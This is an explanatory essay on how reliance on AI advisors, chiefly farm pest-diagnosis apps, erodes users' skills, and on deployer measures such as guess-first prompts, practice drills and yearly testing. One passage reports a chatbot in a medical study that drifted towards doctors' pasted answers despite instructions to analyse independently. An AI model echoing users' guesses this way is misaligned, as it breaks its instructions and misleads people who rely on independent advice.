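Researchers used several mathematical models in 2026 to examine whether such circles could trap a whole population. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), each person either works alone or uses AI. Working alone brings a benefit that rises with skill. Using AI brings a fixed benefit, minus a penalty that grows as more people use it and their work becomes less original. Skill rises while people work alone and falls while they use AI. People occasionally compare results with someone else and tend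 to copy whoever is doing better.

For some levels of AI's benefit, this population can settle into either of two stable states, one with little AI use and high skill and the other with heavy AI use and low skill. The approximate condition for this is

*b*(1 − *η*) / (1 + *ρ*) − *c* > 8*m*.

*b* is what a fully skilled person earns alone, *η* is the skill level left after long reliance on AI (with full skill equal to 1), and *c* is the strength of the originality penalty. *ρ* is how fast skill changes compared with how often people switch, and *m* is how often they switch at random. In words, the loss of skill must push people towards AI more strongly than the penalty and random switching pull them back.

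With *b* = 1, *η* = 0, *c* = 0.25, *m* = 0.002 and *ρ* close to zero, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.016, so the condition holds easily. People take up AI in large numbers only once its benefit passes about 0.93, but they don't give it up until the benefit falls below about 0.33. If skill changes about as fast as people switch (*ρ* near 1), these thresholds move closer together, to 0.96 and 0.79, because those who still work alone have kept their skill and AI users can see that working alone is worthwhile.

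The originality penalty makes sense for writers and designers, but farmers may face almost none, because a correct pest diagnosis is just as useful if the neighbours got one too. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) studies a similar model without the penalty.

In Lambiotte's model, whether a population that relies on AI can return to working alone depends on how fast people relearn, not how fast they forget. Someone who stops using AI starts with almost no skill and must recover enough to be worth copying before giving up. In one example, people return only if AI's benefit falls below 0.32 of what an expert earns. If they relearn twice as fast, a fall to 0.49 is enough. Faster forgetting reduces the number of AI users needed to tip the population into dependence.

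A temporary increase in AI's benefit can also leave a population relying on it permanently. In one simulation, the benefit doubled for a while, as it might during a period of low prices, and then returned to normal. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, about 16 weeks of doubled benefit were enough to have this effect. If farmers reconsider only once a season, it would take about 16 seasons by the same calculation, so a short free trial would be much less dangerous.

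It also matters who holds the remaining skill. In another example, populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill ended up in opposite states. Skill held by people still working alone counted for about three times as much as skill held by AI users, whose skill was fading. This suggests that in a village, one farmer who still inspects her own maize may matter as much as several who have stopped.

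The main versions of both models leave out checking, since a skilled person earns exactly as much from AI as an unskilled one. They also assume that using AI always reduces skill, although some customer-support agents and students in earlier experiments learned from it.

In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model two human abilities that support each other: accumulated knowledge and reasoning about new problems. In one set of calculations, AI weakens reasoning directly but helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. If the help is proportionally smaller than the harm, both abilities decline. If the help is more than about 1.9 times as large, both improve. In between, people know more but reason less well.

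The same model has a tipping point if AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge. Once AI's maximum effect is about 1.23 times the link's normal strength, people's abilities can stop settling at a stable level when AI becomes capable enough. Jolakoski and colleagues chose the sizes of AI's effects instead of estimating them, and they know of no data that follow people's abilities through several years of AI use. The model is useful for working out what to measure, but it can't show which outcome is likely.

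### Knowledge that nobody adds to

Even if each person is better off relying on AI, their community may lose knowledge that none of them was trying to preserve. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of this possibility.

In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how stem borers live, and knowledge of the particular case, such as what is inside a given maize stalk. Knowledge of the case is useless without the general knowledge. People who work to learn about their own case also add a little to what everyone knows. A farmer who opens her maize to see what is eating it may be the first in the district to find a new pest. But she does it for her own crop and doesn't consider the benefit to others.

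AI gives people advice about the particular case, so they make less effort, and the community gains less new general knowledge. Meanwhile, old knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. With less general knowledge to apply, people gain even less from effort, so they reduce it further.

This can end in collapse only if effort responds very strongly to its reward, with an elasticity above 4. At exactly 4, a 10 percent fall in the reward would reduce effort by about a third. Above that level, a community that starts with too little general knowledge loses the rest. If the AI's accuracy also passes a threshold, general knowledge disappears however much the community started with, and the AI's excellent personal advice becomes useless. If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge but doesn't make it collapse.

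Under fairly mild assumptions, people in Acemoglu and colleagues' model are best off in the long run with AI of intermediate accuracy. The researchers therefore consider deliberately making the AI's advice less precise. For farmers, that would mean accepting worse harvests now to avoid a danger that nobody has measured.

The model is theoretical and includes no estimate of the elasticity for farmers or anyone else. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that fits one step of the argument. It found that programmers became less active on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, as they turned to AI for the same help. That doesn't necessarily mean knowledge declined, since many of the missing questions may have been ones that others had already answered.

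Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next. Real communities have grandmothers who pass on what they know, and some people enjoy finding things out even when it doesn't benefit them. Robbins argues that including them would change the model's main results about stability. This seems a fair criticism for farming, where older relatives and neighbours do much of the teaching, but it is less reassuring if young farmers ask their phones instead.

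Farming also differs from the model because plant breeders and entomologists produce much of its knowledge, and they would carry on even if farmers stopped looking at their crops. A chatbot that answers from a library of crop guides mainly supplies general knowledge, which in this model encourages people to investigate their own case. The concern is with products that identify a pest from a photograph, because they replace the farmer's own inspection.

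### What can safely go

A calculator can safely take over a skill such as long division. It almost never makes a mistake, long division doesn't change from year to year, and the manufacturer gains nothing from a wrong answer. The calculator also keeps working if the manufacturer closes down.

Some farm skills are nearly as safe to give up. A farmer can rely on her phone for how much pesticide to mix with a tank of water, because she can read the amount on the bottle if the phone fails. She can probably do without a skill if mistakes do little harm or show up quickly, and if somebody independent of the advisor still has it. American corn growers, for example, do without breeding their own seed.

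Short, scattered outages do not change this much. Suppose a farmer's phone is unavailable for 5 percent of her decisions and wrong on 5 percent of the rest. When it is unavailable, she gets 30 percent of decisions wrong if she has kept her skill and 60 percent if she has lost it. Her overall error rate is then about 6.3 percent with the skill and 7.8 percent without it, both far below her 30 percent error rate before she had a phone. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), another mathematical model, even predicts that occasional AI failures strengthen people's abilities, presumably because they have to practise.

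An outage is more serious when everyone needs advice at once, for example after a storm that also brings down the phone network. Asking a neighbour won't help if the neighbour relied on the same app.

### Withdrawn services, sponsors and strange seasons

If a service closes for good, however, all of the farmer's later decisions depend on what she can still do or relearn. The accounting firm had this problem in 2015, when its managers replaced the old software with a system that lacked the same functions. They hadn't realized how much the accountants depended on the old software. The one employee who had kept up with the rules soon left, errors appeared in clients' balance sheets, and the firm had to call in consultants from the old software's supplier.

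The accountants did recover. They studied manuals and tax law, asked colleagues in other departments and took newly compulsory courses, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. But they had colleagues and courses to learn from, which many farmers lack. Several farm chatbots began as pilots or depend on donors, so their users can't count on having them for decades. Even if the supplier stays in business, it can raise its price or lower its quality once customers have no other way of doing the work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that the accounting firm's loss of skill gave its supplier more bargaining power.

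Commercial bias is harder to detect than a closure. If a pesticide company sponsors an advisor and the advice shifts towards spraying, the mistakes all lead to too much spraying. A needless spray still leaves a healthy crop, so none of the 500 farmers would have a reason to complain. They could protect themselves if they knew how to find and count the pest before buying anything. Failing that, they need someone with no stake in pesticide sales to test the advice.

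Unusual seasons may be the strongest reason for farmers to keep some skill themselves. An advisor that is wrong 1 percent of the time in ordinary years could be wrong 20 percent of the time when a new pest arrives or the rains fail in an unfamiliar way, because its documents and training data describe earlier seasons. For checking to do more good than harm then, a farmer has to be more than four times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, compared with more than 99 times in an ordinary year.

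Suppose one year in ten is like this, and the farmer catches 60 percent of bad advice and wrongly overrides 2 percent of good advice. If she accepts everything, she errs on 2.9 percent of decisions over the decade. If she checks everything, she errs on 3.1 percent, because in ordinary years she overrides good advice more often than she catches bad advice. If she checks only in the unusual year, she errs on about 1.9 percent.

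To do that, she has to recognize that the year is unusual, which is itself a skill. She also has to be as good at checking in the tenth year as she was in the first, after nine seasons in which she was right not to check.

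## What can deployers do to keep users able to check?

A farmer who rarely needs to check her phone's advice gets little practice at checking it, so the deployer is largely responsible for keeping her able to do it. Researchers and users of AI systems have suggested several ways to do this, but most of the evidence comes from experiments that lasted about an hour and counted how often people accepted wrong advice. The participants were mostly online volunteers and doctors rather than farmers, and hardly any of the experiments tested them again months later.

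### Asking for the user's guess first

An app can ask a farmer what she thinks is eating her maize before it shows its own answer. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people stop and think as they decide. Doctors used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose before anyone tried the idea with AI.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three steps deployers can take on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient and explained its choice, but it was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

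When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64 percent of the time if they saw it immediately and 48 percent of the time if they faced one of the three steps. People who faced a step also found the right ingredient more often in these cases, 27 percent of the time compared with 8 percent, but people with no AI found it 49 percent of the time. The three steps worked about equally well, so the experiment can't show that guessing first works better than waiting.

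Across all the questions, the steps made almost no difference to accuracy (57 percent against 56). This implies that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with the steps, at roughly 67 percent instead of 72. On these figures, the steps raise overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. *Who Goes First?* (2022) found a similar trade-off in medical imaging. On one set of findings, when the AI was wrong, people who recorded their own reading first were right 66 percent of the time, against 62 percent for those who saw the AI's reading immediately. When the AI was right, the two groups were right 94 and 96 percent of the time. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

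A newer trial with a chatbot gives even less support for guessing first. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through written cases. Those who answered before consulting the chatbot scored 82 percent and those who consulted it first scored 85 percent, a difference that was not significant. The doctors who consulted it first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

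Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the chatbot was copying the doctors. Its instructions told it to analyse each case independently, but its analysis seemed to drift towards the answers that doctors had pasted in. A farm app should therefore keep the farmer's guess away from the model until the model has produced a diagnosis, because the model may otherwise repeat a wrong guess.

Users who form their own view first are still influenced by the AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier assessment when making their final estimates, and the AI's influence grew under time pressure.

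Deployers can also show users the answer and then ask a question about it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate mistakes. People who had to identify the assumptions behind a plan accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who had to say what would happen if a step changed accepted the most, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so deployers can't rely on users' preferences to choose between such questions.

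The farmer also needs a way to answer "not sure" before the advice appears. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people said they didn't know 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it, even though the advice was sometimes wrong. When people were paid for accuracy, they still said so only 7 percent of the time with the advice.

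Asking for a guess takes little work for the developer and a few seconds for the farmer, but users may resent it. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy thinking hard.

### A sign to look for before acting

A farmer can catch a mistake before she spends money only if the AI's answer includes a sign that distinguishes the suspected pest from its lookalikes, such as the armyworm's upside-down Y marking.

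The closest evidence comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which reports ten experiments in which people judged whether AI-written sentences were true. Showing people only search results and selected passages avoided overreliance, while adding the AI's verdict and confidence caused it. An app for farmers can't copy this design exactly, because a farmer eventually wants a verdict, but it could first describe the sign to look for and withhold its treatment recommendation until she reports what she found.

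Someone has to choose a good sign for each pest, translate it and make sure farmers recognize it from the description. Pictures and recorded speech would help people who can't read. The check still excludes farmers who have poor eyesight or manage a field from a distance, unless a relative can look on their behalf. It also fails when the caterpillars are too young to have clear markings.

### Guidance in place of answers

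An advisor can also withhold its answer and lead the user through the problem. The mathematics tutor that gave hints avoided the harm a plain chatbot did to pupils' exam results. A pest advisor might ask where the holes are, what the droppings look like and whether anything has tunnelled into the stalk.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested ways to help people answer 122 questions that an AI model was unsure about, 76 of which it got wrong. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, they did much better on the questions the model got right but no better on the ones it got wrong. When they saw smaller sub-questions and no AI answers, they showed no sign of overreliance but did about as well as people without help.

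*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI recommendations with support that only presented evidence. People performed equally well with both, but recommendations made them more inclined to say yes. Those who knew more about the task were better at telling cases apart, but just as inclined to say yes as others.

Guidance seems to protect people from bad answers but give them little immediate help. Its main benefit would have to come later, from what they learn, and neither experiment measured that. Guidance is also hardest for the farmers who know least, since they may be unable to answer the questions. A sensible compromise would be to guide a farmer through the two or three pests she sees every season and give direct answers about everything else.

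### Practice without the advisor

For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year studying cancer specialists at a five-site North American hospital system. The specialists had begun using RadPlan, the paper's name for software that drafted radiation treatments for them to review and adjust. Planning became 15 percent faster and the plans improved slightly.

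Staff also showed signs of losing skill. One senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." Dosimetrists, who work out the radiation doses, used to make three or four plans by hand for a case but now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three of them said they had become slower at planning by hand. In an informal exercise, a couple of them made a plan without the software and took longer than they once had.

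Some staff found their own ways to stay in practice. One person made at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist got colleagues to predict RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. Participants later proposed monthly drills without AI, using some of the time the software saved. Nobody tested whether any of these measures preserved skill, and an administrator who has promised faster planning may not want to use the saved time for practice.

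An app could help farmers practice by sending them a photograph of a damaged plant once a month, letting them name the cause, and then explaining the answer. Each exercise would take a minute and put no crop at risk. Photographs wouldn't teach farmers to open a plant's whorl, though, so some exercises should send them into their own fields. Farmers who share a phone or can't afford the data would miss out, and those who most need practice may be the most likely to ignore it.

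### Seeing what colleagues did

RadPlan's users also worried that they were accepting plans without knowing why. A few months into the study, the researchers added a panel beside the AI's plan that showed who had done what in earlier cases, and when and why. A note might explain that a patient's visa had affected the choice of treatment, information the AI had no access to. Only clinicians could see the notes, and they could hide their names. The hospital kept the notes out of its performance data.

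Specialists said the notes showed them where the AI tended to fail and made them less inclined to follow it blindly. Seeing colleagues overrule it reminded some of them that they had been approving plans too quickly. A few said that watching how others handled difficult cases had improved their manual skills. One team used the records to oppose a staff cut, and a doctor counted 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed in one month.

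These findings come from 42 people: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. Over a year, Ehsan and colleagues conducted 24 interviews, held five workshops and observed 52 sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked. These methods are good for learning how a tool changes people's habits, and a year is far longer than most studies last. But the paper reports no comparison group without the notes, no count of bad plans caught before and after, and no test of manual planning. The claim that the notes protected skill is therefore based on what people said about themselves.

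Davis and colleagues describe Facebook and WhatsApp groups in which farmers reason together about their problems. A deployer could let such a group see a farmer's photograph, the app's advice, what the farmer did and how the crop turned out. Ideally the group would include someone whose knowledge doesn't come from the app, such as a graduate of a farmer field school.

Extension officers could join too. An officer whose 5,000 farmers each asked the app ten questions a year could not review all 50,000 answers, but she could go through 20 cases a month with a group, some drawn at random and some that a farmer had doubted. She should look at each photograph before she sees the app's answer, so that her opinion is independent. These groups need somebody to run them, and they can leave out women and young people, as extension services often have.

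### Planted errors

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly putting mistakes into an AI system's advice to see whether users notice. It compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. The organizer chooses an error that a competent user should catch, assesses the risk, runs the drill and corrects any harm. Afterwards everyone involved learns what happened. Users who missed the error get a warning, and those who keep missing errors take a course.

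Hunter and colleagues propose this but report no trial of it. They warn that it may make staff anxious, or lead them to reject good advice or switch to other AI systems that nobody monitors. They also advise against live drills when the organizer can't be sure of stopping the mistake in time, and suggest a separate training setting when decisions are irreversible.

That rule clearly applies to pesticide doses. A farmer may mix and spray the chemical within an hour, and a correction won't reach her if her phone has no signal. She may also pass the wrong dose on to neighbours whom the deployer can't trace. Even a planted error that understates the dose could make her lose the crop. A deployer should plant errors only in an announced exercise that involves no real field. The farmer will probably be more alert than usual, so the exercise will measure how well she can check advice rather than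 how often she normally does.

### Saying what has changed and who pays

Farmers would find an app easier to judge if it stayed the same for a season. When a change can't wait, the deployer could announce it in a short voice message, such as "The advice on maize pests changed this week." The deployer could also name the document behind each recommendation and disclose whether sellers of a recommended product pay for the service. Davis and colleagues list advice tied to sales among the ways extension can exploit farmers.

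No experiment seems to have tested such notices on farmers. In the evidence on sources, people often take the mere presence of a link as a sign of accuracy, so farmers may treat a notice the same way. Disclosing a sponsor also doesn't show a farmer which recommendations the sponsor has influenced. Pairing the disclosure with a prompt to count the pests before buying anything would be more useful.

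Notices take little effort, but freezing a version for a season also delays improvements, so the deployer would need to make an exception for fixing dangerous mistakes. Someone who doesn't know what a model is won't understand a message about a "new model". Chigozie-Okwum and colleagues recommend involving farmers in an app's design, which would at least show the deployer which messages they understand.

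### Reporting bad advice

A farmer who spots a mistake can protect other users only if she can report it easily and someone acts on the report. A button or a spoken phrase would make reporting easy. Acting on the report requires an agronomist who can judge the complaint, correct the advice and warn everyone who received it.

Many complaints will be wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode the AI's advice in 30.5 percent of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. One of the RadPlan physicists wanted the software to lower its confidence wherever he kept overruling it. That might work with experts, but a system that learned automatically from overrides like those in the experiment would often lower its confidence in correct advice.

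Suppose 10,000 farmers each get ten answers in a season and object to 1 percent of them. An agronomist who can handle 50 reports a day would need 20 working days to review all 1,000. A large service could afford this, but a small charity perhaps could not. The agronomist should also review some answers that nobody complained about, because farmers rarely discover that a spray was unnecessary. People who are reluctant to contradict an official service will report least, so the reporting channel should accept anonymous reports and reports made through a neighbour.

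### A better answer about the maize

The phone in the first example named fall armyworm and gave an insecticide and a dose. A better app would first ask the farmer what she thinks is eating her maize, with pictures of an armyworm and a stem borer and a button for "not sure". It would then read this aloud in her language:

> This could be fall armyworm, but stem borers make similar holes. Don't buy or spray anything yet. Open the funnel of young leaves on five damaged plants and look for a caterpillar with a pale upside-down Y on its head and four dark spots in a square near its tail. Then split open the most damaged stalk. If you find the Y and the spots, send a close-up photograph to get advice on treatment. If you find a caterpillar or pupa inside the stalk, it is probably a borer, and spraying the leaves will do little. If you find neither, or the caterpillar is too small to see clearly,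 send a photograph of what you found. If this advice turns out to be wrong, press the red button or say "wrong advice". An agronomist will answer within two days and warn other farmers if needed.

The diagnosis is still wrong, but now the farmer will probably find this out when she splits the stalk. She loses one plant and spends perhaps half an hour on the check. Nobody has tested this wording, and a deployer should try it on farmers before relying on it.

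### Measuring whether it works

To find out whether its users are losing the ability to check, a deployer would have to test a sample of them every year. Here is a possible design for an app that reaches villages in random order:

| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Sample | 400 users from 40 villages and 400 farmers from 40 villages still waiting for the app, drawn afresh each year |
| Diagnosis | Ten damaged plants to identify with phones off |
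| Checking | Twenty recommendations to accept or reject with phones off, ten of them wrong, with no real crop involved |
| Main outcome | The gap in *d′* between users and waiting farmers, compared with the gap before the app arrived |
| Threshold | Act if users have lost 0.25 or more relative to the waiting farmers |

A loss of 0.25 would result if users' hit rate fell from 60 to 50 percent while their false rejection rate stayed at 10 percent. With this sample, the margin of error would be roughly 0.2 if farmers in the same village are only slightly alike, so a smaller loss could easily be noise. At $10 per test, testing would cost $8,000 a year, or less than a cent per user for a service with a million users.

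Some of the wrong recommendations should be to spray when there is no need, and others to leave a serious pest alone. If every mistake in the test were a needless spray, a farmer who distrusts all pesticides would look like an expert. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment with a similar problem. After training with different kinds of AI support, 289 medical students diagnosed cases without AI. In the part that mattered most, the right answer was always "positive", so students could score well just by saying "positive" more readily.

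The tester could also label a random half of the recommendations as the app's and the rest as a neighbour's. If users catch fewer mistakes under the app's name, they are relying on it too much, and the deployer should change how it presents its answers. If they have become worse at catching mistakes under either name, and at naming the pest, they need more practice. Before leaving, the tester should tell everyone which recommendations were wrong.

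Experiments have shown that such tests are feasible. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right treatment plan 84.0 percent of the time with correct AI estimates and 67.3 percent with deliberately wrong ones. The cases were simulated, so no patient was at risk.

Deployers will be most tempted to drop the comparison group. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a four-week study in which talking to an AI system improved people's judgments while they had it, but their unaided judgment of new claims got worse over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so the cause of the decline is unclear. Once every village has the app, a deployer can no longer compare users with people still waiting for it, but the deployer could introduce monthly practice in half the villages and test whether farmers there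 do better than farmers in the other half.

### Speed, literacy and money

Most of these measures slow people down, and whether that helps depends on how much time they have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of documents and write an essay justifying a decision. With only 10 minutes, people who had a chatbot from the start scored 3.5 to 3.8 on average, and people who began alone scored 1.9 to 2.8. With 30 minutes, those who began alone scored about 5.8, and those who had the chatbot from the start scored 4.5 to 4.7. The differences between individual groups at 30 minutes were not significant, but the overall reversal between the two time limits was.

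*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that under time pressure people were quicker when they saw the AI's advice first, but also relied on it too much. A farmer usually has days to decide what to do about a caterpillar, so an app can send her to look at the field before giving its advice. If a child has just swallowed pesticide, the app should immediately tell her how to get help.

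Low literacy makes every extra step harder, and many users in the Kenya and Bihar pilots already had trouble understanding some of the information. Long spoken instructions are hard to remember, so an app might give one check at a time and let the farmer replay it. If the added steps drive away farmers with little schooling, the average score on the yearly test will rise even if nobody has learned anything, so the deployer should also test people who have stopped using the app.

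Commercial incentives may be the hardest obstacle. A farmer who learns to recognize armyworm asks fewer questions about it, so a deployer that reports its success in questions answered will seem to be failing. Ratings create the same pressure, since users tend to dislike steps that make them think. The conflict would be worst for a deployer that earns a commission on pesticide, because a good field check will often show that the farmer doesn't need any.

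### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the companies that develop "high-risk" systems to make human oversight possible. Hunter and colleagues quote its passage on the risk of people "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced". Article 26 requires deployers of these systems to assign overseers with the necessary competence and authority.

The Act originally scheduled these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. Whether the duties bind an organization in December 2026 depends on the proposed delay.

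The date makes no difference for most farm advice, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes education, hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, but not advice about crops. A system that decides whether a farmer qualifies for public benefits could be covered, but a chatbot that identifies caterpillars normally would not be. The Act also rarely applies to services for farmers in Kenya or India.

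A broader duty that took effect in February 2025 required organizations that provide or use any AI system to make sure their staff understood AI well enough for their work, though the European Commission has proposed shifting this duty to governments. It would apply to a European extension service whose officers use a chatbot, but it would not oblige the service to keep farmers able to check the advice.

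Deployers of farm advisors are therefore mostly free to decide whether to do any of this. The governments and donors that pay for many of these services could require it by contract, for instance by making part of the payment depend on running the yearly test and publishing the results.
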